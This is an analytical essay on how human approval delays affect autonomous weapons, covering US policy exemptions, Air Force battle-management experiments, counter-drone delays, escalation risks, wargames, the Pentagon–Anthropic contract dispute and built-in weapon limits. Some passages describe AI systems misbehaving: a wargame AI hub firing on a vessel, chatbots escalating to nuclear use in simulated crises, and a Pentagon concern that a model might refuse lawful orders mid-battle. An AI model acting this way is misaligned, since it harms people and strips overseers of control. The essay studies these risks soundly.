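If an operator can review 12 targets a minute, the average delay is 10 seconds when 6 targets appear each minute. The delay rises to 30 seconds at 10 targets a minute and to a full minute at 11, even though the operator works at the same speed. An approval rule can therefore seem fast enough in an exercise with a moderate number of targets but fail in a heavier attack.

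### The American exemption for urgent defence

American policy treats defence against such attacks as a special case. The latest public text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts autonomous weapons from its senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- The weapon selects and engages only materiel.
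- Its job is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

The wording covers both kinds of delay, because a time-critical attack leaves a person too little time to make even one decision, and a saturation attack requires more decisions than a person can make in time.

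The exemption removes the senior review and little else. Exempt weapons must still be tested and let people exercise appropriate judgment over force, and their operators must still obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. The Department of Defense also requires its acquisition guidance to make programmes document why a weapon qualifies. The exemption does not require crews to use the automatic mode. A commander can still insist on approving every shot, and C-RAM, the gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, keeps a human approval step.

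The text does not specify how many seconds make an attack time-critical. The faster missile in the example probably qualifies. The slower one gives the crew more than a minute to decide, yet most officers would call any missile heading for their ship urgent. A stricter test would count the chances to intercept the attack that are lost while waiting for approval. A single 10-second approval would lose no shots against the slower missile and half the available shots against the faster one.

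Two neighbouring exemptions do not depend on urgency. One covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The case for skipping approval is weaker there than for crewed ones, since losing an empty boat costs money but no lives would be lost on board. The other covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, under a separate policy on non-lethal weapons. This could include an unsupervised jammer that selects drones by itself. Jamming a friendly drone by mistake is usually less serious than shooting down a friendly aircraft, though the drone may do harm where it comes down.

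Time also affects the directive's general standard. Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that determine what level of human judgment is "appropriate". This is sensible, but it gives designers an incentive to leave operators less time. A force that buys short-range sensors or puts one operator in charge of ten batteries will have less time for each decision and a better argument for leaving the person out.

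### When waiting costs little

The same 10-second wait for approval can make no difference to one attack and ruin another, depending on how fast the target moves. In that time, a bridge does not move, a person on foot covers about 15 metres, a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres, and the faster missile covers 8.5 kilometres.

A weapon's flight to a fixed target usually takes far longer than the decision to strike. If approval takes another 10 seconds, a cruise missile that needs 68 minutes to reach a depot arrives 0.25% later. A reviewer could even take an hour to look for recent photographs of the site, because the depot would still be there. Removing the final approval would have saved almost no useful time at Minab either.

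A mobile target may leave before the attack. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stays in place for 10 minutes on average after a drone finds it, and is equally likely to drive off at any moment. The share of launchers that escape during the approval is:

*share lost = 1 − e^(−approval time / average stay)*

The force loses about 1.7% of targets if approval takes 10 seconds, 18% if it takes 2 minutes, and 63% if it takes 10 minutes. It would lose very few if the operator had authority to decide, but could lose most of them if the operator had to find a senior officer, explain the situation and wait for a call back. Letting someone closer to the screen decide may recover nearly all of the lost attacks while keeping a person in control.

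Long patrols leave even more time for human approval. If a drone searches for eight hours and finds six targets, a one-minute approval for each takes 6 minutes out of 480, and less if the drone keeps searching while it waits. The delay matters more if the targets appear only briefly, such as radars that are switched on for 20 seconds at a time.

People on foot are harder to identify than incoming missiles, so a second look matters most for them, and they usually move slowly enough to allow one. A fighter about to fire a rocket at a patrol is an exception, because he can kill within seconds. Still, waiting for approval tends to do the least harm with the targets that are hardest to judge and the most with fast incoming weapons. This is a fairly strong argument for using different rules for missile defence and for attacks on people. However, incoming missiles are not always easy to recognise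 either, as Patriot crews showed when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### The cost in staff

Human control takes time, and it also keeps the people who control a weapon from doing other work. Three to six people work on each small attack drone. According to CSIS, a typical strike mission involves a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack.

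At that rate, 100 simultaneous strikes would occupy 300 to 600 people. But only the commander's job is to approve the strike. A fully autonomous drone would still need an engineer to prepare its explosive, and the pilot is there because the drone can't fly the mission by itself. Better navigation and last-stage guidance could save most of the pilots' time while the commander still approves each strike. Removing the approval would save at most one person per team, and probably less, since one commander can decide on several attacks in turn.

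Suppose the 100 drones fly themselves, and one person needs 30 seconds to approve each target. Approving all 100 targets takes 50 minutes, far less labour than 100 pilots. But if all the drones find their targets at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes and may run out of battery before then. Keeping the longest wait to 5 minutes would take ten approvers. A force has to staff for the busiest minutes, even if the approvers have little to do for the rest of the day.

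Defending a base takes many working hours for the same reason. Staffing one seat at a control desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people working 40-hour weeks can cover. If operators alternate half-hours of watching and rest, as in Mackworth's wartime research on vigilance, the base needs more than eight people, unless the resting operators can do other useful work. A supervised weapon needs this watch as much as a semi-autonomous one does, so supervision saves time mainly by letting one person oversee several weapons.

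Bondar and Mande argue in the same CSIS paper that human operators cannot process the volume of data or keep up with the pace of decisions that future uncrewed forces will require. They are surely right about the data, since they want software that can manage millions of simultaneous feeds. But there are far fewer attacks than feeds, so software could sort all the data and leave a person a few hundred decisions a day. Whether people can keep up with those depends on how many arrive together and how long each can wait.

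### What the Air Force experiments measured

The US Air Force has tested how much time software can save in *battle management*, the work of matching aircraft, weapons and other resources to tasks. It calls the experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The first was a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. Military operators and software developers built prototypes together there, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

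The second, in August 2025, compared software with teams of people. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines produced recommendations in less than 10 seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. The article adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

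The 70% validity rate matters as much as the speed. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, about 90 of those 300 are not, and even at 90%, about 30 would be invalid. At 10 seconds per solution, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check one hour's output. In practice, the software would have to rank its options and show the commander a few, and the commander would depend on the ranking without seeing the options left out.

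Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that in a third experiment, in September 2025, the best of several AI tools produced courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. In the second experiment, the machines had only matched people on accuracy. But picking the best tool after the test somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, since a commander has to choose one before the battle. The scenario also involved several services and kinds of warfare, which Air Force training does not typically cover, so specialists in such operations might have done better.

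These results are good evidence that people should no longer draw up every option by hand. They are much weaker evidence about human approval, because the experiments compared ways of producing plans and did not compare weapons with and without a person's permission to fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes machines exploring many courses of action, only some of which are carried out, so a person or a machine still has to choose among them.

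Software can save more time in planning than human review adds. Suppose people need 10 minutes to draw up a plan and software needs 10 seconds. With a one-minute human review, the software's plan is ready in 70 seconds, more than eight times as fast as the human plan. Dropping the review would make it 60 times as fast, but saving that minute is useful only if the target or threat leaves no time for review. An experiment could measure the effect of review time by running the same attacks with no review, a 10-second review and a one-minute review, and counting the missed targets and wrong attacks under each.

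### Where counter-drone defence loses time

Small drones have made the time problem more common, because they are cheap enough to send in large numbers and hard to detect until they are close. The American effort to speed up the response has nevertheless concentrated on administrative delays. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum targeted slow safety reviews and slow permission to use radio frequencies. The memorandum also ordered a single approval process that would clear tested software for use in days or weeks instead of months.

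*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge. Neither version, as reported, changes how an operator approves a shot. If a base waits three months for permission to install a jammer, removing the 10 seconds an operator takes to approve a shot will not protect the base during those months.

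Recording the risk of inaction is a good idea, because otherwise an official who refuses everything appears to have made no mistakes. But if the task force receives a report of every refusal and no equally regular reports of shots at the wrong aircraft, its figures will exaggerate the harm done by caution. Drone incidents over American bases also vary, and some have reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed in the air for a long time, raising fears of spying. An operator has plenty of time to identify a drone that stays over a base for an hour, provided somebody nearby has the authority to act.

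Approval at the control desk becomes difficult in two situations. One is a large raid by slow drones. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile, according to CSIS. If such drones fly at 50 metres a second and a defender first sees them 10 kilometres away, the defender has 200 seconds to respond. The delay for approval doesn't matter against a single drone. At the earlier timings of 3 seconds for each attack and 5 for each approval, one weapon can deal with 25 drones if it waits for each approval and 66 if it does not. Requiring approval therefore makes no difference against a raid of 20 drones, but lets 15 through in a raid of 40.

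The other is a small, fast drone that appears late, perhaps from behind a line of trees. At 30 metres a second, it arrives about 17 seconds after a sensor detects it 500 metres away. In that time, a weapon can attack five such drones if it does not wait for approval, but only two if it does. There seem to be no public measurements of how long operators take to approve a shot at a drone, so the 5 seconds assumed here is a guess. If approval takes 15 seconds, the weapon could not attack even one drone in time.

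## Whether faster opponents force humans out of the decision

A delay of a few seconds matters less if the enemy accepts the same delay. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, told the New York Times in November 2023 that opponents probably would not, and that deciding on each attack individually could mean losing.

The argument runs:

1. When two similar forces fight, the faster one wins.
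2. Approving attacks one by one takes enough time to determine which side is faster.
3. Rivals will stop doing it.
4. A state that carries on will therefore lose.

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, warned in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. General John Murray, who ran the US Army's modernisation command, asked in 2021 whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions against a drone swarm, and whether a human in the loop was necessary. The retired Marine general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain coined "hyperwar" for fighting in which humans make almost none of the decisions.

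Chinese writers make similar forecasts. Chen Hanghui, a Chinese army academic, has written of a battlefield "singularity" beyond which humans cannot keep up with machines. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms maker Norinco, predicted that no people would fight on future battlefields. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes AI as a major part of the race between the two countries for military advantage.

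Not all of them want to remove people from every decision. Robert Work would have delegated authority to machines only for tasks that happen faster than people can react, such as electronic warfare. Much of the disagreement is over how many tasks are that fast.

### Whether speed wins battles

The first premise comes largely from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the cycle sooner leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. But human approval takes up only part of the cycle, and a force can gain more time by seeing the enemy first.

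On 26 February 1991, during a sandstorm in the Iraqi desert, an American cavalry troop with nine tanks destroyed about 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own. Its crews had thermal sights that worked through the blowing sand, and they decided on every shot themselves. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, mattered as much as American technology, and neither explanation depends on how long gunners waited for permission to fire.

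A formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War makes it possible to compare speed with numbers. If every weapon on each side can see and fire at every enemy:

*fighting strength = kills per weapon per minute × (number of weapons)²*

If waiting for approval halves the rate at which each drone destroys targets, the force can make up for it with 41% more drones, because 1.41 squared is about 2. If each attack already takes ten minutes of searching and flying, waiting another ten seconds for approval lowers the rate by less than 2%, and the force needs less than 1% more drones to make up for it. A country that can build drones cheaply might accept either increase, provided it can also find the people to approve the attacks.

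The formula fits real battles only roughly and does not cover a fight that the first salvo decides. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who wrote a standard book on fleet tactics, advised commanders to attack effectively first. His advice supports the argument for speed, but a fleet has to find the enemy before it can attack, and the search may take hours. Taking ten seconds to approve an attack would matter only if the fleets found each other at almost the same moment.

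### Where approval is the bottleneck

The second premise holds for close-range missile defence and some massed attacks, where a delay of a few seconds can leave the defender with one fewer chance to fire. It does not hold for most attacks on fixed targets.

Air combat falls somewhere between. In August 2020 a program made by the American company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun fights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which no real fighter has, but the result still suggests that a human pilot could be a serious handicap in a close dogfight. The program could keep its advantage in manoeuvre without choosing whom to attack, because a person could approve the target beforehand.

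Supporters of autonomy have a better argument when the enemy can jam the radio, because a weapon that can't receive the operator's approval has to wait indefinitely, however quickly the operator decides.

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined this problem in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They adapted a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles. Players fought a baseline game and an AI game between small American and Russian ground forces. The rules made the robots vulnerable to countermeasures such as jamming. Players often used the robots as bait. Compared with both fully autonomous and crewed vehicles, remotely operated ones had disadvantages that the enemy could easily exploit.

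People also decide when to fire in crewed vehicles, so the comparison with them suggests that the trouble lay more in operating a vehicle from a distance than in human judgment. However, two games whose designers chose the vehicles' abilities cannot establish how large the difference would be in combat. An army that put people back into the vehicles would solve the radio problem but put their lives at risk.

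### What rivals say and what they build

China called in 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what people expect. This definition would exclude a supervised autonomous weapon with a working stop button, along with many weapons that meet the American definition of autonomous.

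China's arms purchases and sales suggest that it is willing to go further with autonomous weapons than a casual reading of its diplomacy implies. It bought Israeli Harpy drones in the 1990s and later displayed its own similar radar-hunting drone. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. Such advertisements are weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces use or how they set the controls.

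Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing law is enough, and its V2U drone probably has a mode in which it selects its own targets. Russia is therefore better evidence for the third premise than China is. But Russian forces have an immediate reason to use such a drone, because Ukraine jams their radio links. Their use of it is weak evidence of whether they would remove people from decisions when communications work.

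The United States permits autonomous weapons after a senior review, and has had supervised missile defences for decades. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) reports that the country is also developing fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to create a "hellscape" for a Chinese force invading Taiwan. A planner in Beijing could cite these programmes, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum ordering faster adoption of AI, to make the same argument about the United States that Kendall made about its opponents. Each country can then use the other's preparations as proof that human approval cannot last.

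But armed forces have selfish reasons to keep control. A commander who does not know what the weapons will do cannot easily coordinate an attack, protect friendly aircraft or stop firing when a ceasefire begins. Keating cites a 2019 paper in which Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, stressed how much militaries value information and control over decisions in a crisis. In a small example from 2003, American commanders restricted the automatic fire of Patriot batteries after the batteries shot down friendly aircraft, even though a war was under way.

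### Whether keeping approval means losing

Even if a rival removes human approval, a state benefits from doing the same only if the added speed outweighs the harm from accidents. In an invented example, a state gains 1 point if it alone is faster and loses 3 if it alone is slower. Removing approval also loses it the same number of points for accidents, whatever the rival does.

| The state's choice | Score if the rival keeps approval | Score if the rival removes it |
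|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | −3 |
| Remove it, accidents cost 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove it, accidents cost 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Remove it, accidents cost 4 | −3 | −4 |

If accidents lower a side's score by 0.5, each side does better by removing approval, whatever its rival does. Both sides remove it and score −0.5, although both would have scored 0 by keeping it. The competitive argument assumes this situation, which game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

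If the penalty for accidents is 2, each state does best by copying the other. Both can safely keep human approval as long as each believes the other is keeping it, but a false report that the rival has removed it could lead both to remove it and score −2. If the penalty is 4, a state should keep human approval even if its rival does not.

The consequences vary by mission. A ship alone on the ocean with missiles coming in may resemble the first case, and a drone hunting people in a crowded city may resemble the last. Competition with faster opponents therefore justifies speed much better in some missions than in others, and the general claim that "the enemy will do it" is not enough to justify it in any of them.

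### How speed can make both sides less safe

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare as a possible source of instability, along with machine miscalculation, accidents and the loss of human "firebreaks" that might stop a conflict from growing. A faster weapon gives the opponent less time to understand an attack and to defend against it.

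Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation researcher, gave Keating a hypothetical example in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. Battle management software then assigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This may be the quickest solution, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment worries about success as well as error. If AI allowed the United States to quickly win a war with China over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

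Leaders may also remove people from the decision to fire to make a threat more convincing. In Horowitz's 2019 thought experiment, President Kennedy announces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that American ships will automatically fire on any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade. Like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, Kennedy can no longer back down. But the threat works only if Soviet leaders believe the ships are in automatic mode, and that is a software setting nobody can see from outside. Kennedy also loses the chance to spare a ship that crosses the blockade by mistake.

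### The 2010 flash crash

The best-known example of machines triggering one another comes from financial markets. On 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling, an investment firm started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked a major share index. According to the regulators' report, the firm's computer program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

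High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster, and the price fell further. In one 14-second period the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour.

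The seller's program followed its instructions, and the damage came from how it interacted with other trading programs. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted placing large orders that he intended to cancel, although economists disagree about how much they contributed to the crash. In *Army of None*, Scharre uses the crash to explain the danger of a "flash war", in which two countries' weapons react to each other before anyone can step in.

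The Chicago exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the futures for five seconds, which helped end the crash. Prices started to recover once trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

An exchange can do this because every order passes through its computers and traders have to accept its rules to trade. In a war, no neutral party can see both sides' weapons or order them all to stop, and a country that pauses by itself may lose ships while the enemy keeps firing. Nobody can reverse a sinking afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, but leaders need minutes to talk and must first find out what their own weapons have done.

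Suppose each side's software takes five seconds to answer an attack with one that is 50% larger. A single missile leads to a salvo of about 130 within a minute. If each answer is instead half the size of the last attack, the exchange dies out within a few rounds, however fast the software is. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles does not escalate the exchange, because it fires nothing at the attacker. Speed is therefore most dangerous in weapons that retaliate, where it leaves people no time to correct a retaliation rule that proves too aggressive.

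A slower near miss occurred during the war with Iran in spring 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, but the report, which an analyst had produced with the help of AI, was false. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). One source thought it had "almost started a war".

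People made the decisions in this case, and the mistake still spread. But boarding a ship takes preparation, which probably gave someone time to find the mistake. An automatic attack based on the same report might have left no time to do so.

### Wargames about machine speed

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND used a wargame to explore how autonomous forces might change a conventional crisis in East Asia involving China, the United States and American allies. Players signaled resolve and commitment by choosing among autonomous settings for their forces, much as Kennedy does in Horowitz's thought experiment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

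RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. However, replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to allies. These findings are useful warnings about what could happen, but one exploratory game can't show how often it would. The players' behaviour may have depended on the scenario and on how its designers expected future machines to act. RAND recommended further games with other scenarios.

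In March 2024 Breaking Defense described a later wargame about the South China Sea in which both superpowers deployed large numbers of drone aircraft, boats and small submarines. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, helped develop the game. The article pointed out that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link works.

Keating took part in another Hoover game in autumn 2025, in which the players had to decide about human control. Washington staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders during a crisis over Taiwan. Their naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defence of every ship in the force. The hub had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

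Every group kept the hub in a mode that required a human order before firing, however dangerous the crisis became. The hub malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American vessel and killed some of its crew. In the game, that brought the two countries close to war.

The players' choices are evidence against the idea that competition will force leaders to give up human approval. The evidence is modest, because American civilians in a conference room may not act like Chinese generals who expect to lose a fleet. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence about whether approval makes accidents less likely. To test that, researchers would have to let some groups use automatic fire, require others to get approval, and make accidents depend on what the players and software did.

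CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that used random assignment to vary a rival's AI capability, but did not vary who approved attacks. The rival's capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which generally combined diplomatic, economic and other measures. This suggests that national leaders may feel less pressure from a rival's AI than officers responsible for stopping the rival's missiles do.

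Letting AI make leaders' decisions might bring different dangers. Keating reports a February 2026 study from King's College London in which chatbots were extremely likely to use tactical nuclear weapons in simulated crises. Other researchers have found that suitable prompts produce more restrained choices. These studies do not measure how well a missile battery recognises an aircraft, but they are a reason not to assume that a faster decision-maker would be as cautious as a human leader.

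### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The competitive argument already influences how the United States organises its forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the command in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it and bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Each service will also set up its own command to work under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

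The stated concern behind the new U.S. command for autonomous warfare is mainly the speed of buying weapons. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that has not kept pace with technological change. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission does not include removing human approval.

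Hegseth named the effort to create the command Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers helped a smaller army defeat the French. He compared the longbow to cheap drones that can defeat expensive older weapons. His argument is about cost and numbers, and an army can accept it while still requiring a person to approve each target. But if the command fields far more drones without far more operators, the shortage of operators will push commanders from approving targets towards supervising the drones, even if no enemy has become faster.

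A memo of 30 November requires the project's leaders to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They plan an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, broadly in line with the late-2027 start that Trevithick (2026) reported in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not give it.

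### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, concerns who may rule out fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

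Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

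Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it has restrictions because AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons. It also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if an overly constrained model shut down unexpectedly. He and Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denied.

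The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a supplier whose software might refuse a lawful order in the middle of a battle. That worry is about who sets the limits, and it would apply equally to a contract that banned some slow and harmless use. It does not show that a person takes too long to approve an attack. The speed argument also applies poorly to a language model like Claude, which is better suited to planning attacks and proposing targets than to shooting down a rocket in a split second. Planning usually leaves time for somebody to review the result.

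Anthropic's position also has weaknesses. Its ban is only as clear as the term "fully autonomous weapons", whose meaning is disputed. An objection based on reliability should change if the technology becomes reliable enough, which raises the question of who would decide that it has.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

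Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still buy a model from a company that accepts its terms.

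## Limits built into the weapon and its mission

Before a weapon gets near a target, commanders can limit where it may attack, for how long, how many times and what kinds of object. Such limits seldom slow an attack, because nobody has to look at a screen and respond before the weapon fires. The drawback is that some targets escape attack. For example, a drone that may attack only inside one valley will not attack an enemy launcher in the next.

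### What each limit does

Most of these limits act on a factor in the damage model, such as ammunition, firing rate, reach or time to correction. They are most useful when they do not rely on the targeting software, because that software may have failed.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Does it still work if the targeting software is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon strays somewhere its commander never considered | Yes, if it navigates by separate means |
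| Duration | The situation changes after launch | Yes, with a separate timer |
| Target type | The weapon attacks something outside its purpose | Not if the same software labels the targets |
| Ammunition | One fault leads to many attacks | Yes |
| Firing rate | Attacks come faster than anyone can stop them | Yes, with a separate timer |
| Protected zone | The weapon fires at friendly forces | Yes, if it has their correct positions |
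| Automatic shutdown | A fault continues and nobody steps in | Only if a separate device detects the fault |
| Second sensor | Something fools the first sensor | Only if the same thing does not fool both |
| Approval of a bounded group | The weapon attacks objects that no person has considered | Not if the software decides what belongs to the group |

A cap on ammunition can be very simple, such as a counter that locks the launcher after every three attacks until a person resets it. The faulty battery from the earlier example has 20 rounds and can make 12 attacks a minute. With this counter and nobody at the desk, the fault would cause 3 wrong attacks instead of 20. An operator who wrongly resets the counter half the time would allow about 6 on average, compared with about 1 if the same operator had to approve each attack. In a real raid, a 5-second reset would lower the battery's rate from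 12 attacks a minute to 9, but the rate would not drop if the operator could reset the counter while the battery was still working through its three shots.

Reducing a battery's rate of fire is a cruder way to limit the damage. Cutting it from 12 attacks a minute to 4 gives the supervisor three times as long to notice each mistake, but the battery can then fire only a third as many shots in a saturation attack.

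Mines can stay dangerous long after they are laid, but they can be given a time limit without sophisticated software. A 1996 protocol to the UN's convention on conventional weapons requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A battery that runs flat can serve as the backup, disabling the mine if the self-destruct mechanism fails.

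The area in which a weapon is allowed to attack can be smaller if the weapon arrives quickly, because the target has had less time to move. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 2 kilometres after two minutes, a circle of about 13 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle is about 314 square kilometres and contains many more civilian vehicles. A drone already overhead can therefore be limited to a much smaller area than one that has to fly in from the rear. But if the enemy fakes the satellite signals the drone navigates by, it may attack outside the limit while its computer shows it inside.

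Limits on target type are weak because they depend on the software identifying targets correctly. A weapon restricted to armoured vehicles could still attack a bus if its software labels the bus as one. A rule based on a simple measurement is more reliable. A gun that can fire only at objects moving faster than 200 metres a second will not shoot at pedestrians or cars, however the software labels them, although it could still shoot at a fast jet. Shortening the list of permitted targets can also help. If the Patriot system's criteria had matched only the missiles Iraq was likely to have, it might not have shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

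A *second sensor of a different kind* can check the first without the delay of waiting for a human. Suppose radar mistakes one harmless object in 100 for a target, and so does an infrared camera. If their mistakes are unrelated and the weapon fires only when both agree, it will attack one harmless object in 10,000. It will also miss more real targets, because if each sensor recognises 95% of them, both will recognise only about 90%. The benefit shrinks if some objects fool both sensors. If one harmless object in 1,000 does, the weapon's error rate will be at least one in 1,000, ten times the rate with unrelated mistakes. An enemy can also fool both sensors deliberately with a heated metal decoy.

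Naval guns have long had cut-outs that prevent them from firing when the barrel points at their own ship. These are the simplest protected zones, and they work without identifying the target. Moving objects are harder to protect this way. A cut-out on USS Jarrett that protected only the Jarrett would not have stopped its Phalanx from hitting USS Missouri in 1991.

*Automatic shutdown* is useful when the supervisor is absent or too slow. The trigger could be a failed self-test, a lost radio link or an implausible number of targets. The last is hard to rely on because a sudden crowd of missiles on the display can mean either that the battery is wrongly labelling everything in the sky as hostile or that it is working properly under a saturation attack. A threshold low enough to catch the fault may switch off the defence during a real attack, and an enemy who learns the threshold can trigger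 the shutdown with cheap decoys. A mismatch between the battery's picture and that of another radar would be a better trigger, provided the link between them works.

A person can also approve a *bounded group* of targets and cap the number of attacks. An operator who counts nine tanks in a field might approve up to nine attacks in that field during the next ten minutes. If the tanks scatter, the drones have to stop at the edge of the field. The cap keeps the drones from attacking one target after another across a whole district, but it does not ensure that each of the nine attacks hits one of the nine tanks.

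None of these limits corrects a mistake in the plan. If planners wrongly believe that a school is a barracks, they will draw the permitted area around the school.

### C-RAM

The US Army's C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system combines automatic limits with human approval. It is a land version of the Phalanx gun, and the Army sent it to Iraq in the mid-2000s to protect bases. Radar detects an incoming shell, and software calculates its path and aims the gun. The software also sets up no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, and a person must approve each target. Scharre presents the system as an example of people and machines making up for each other's weaknesses.

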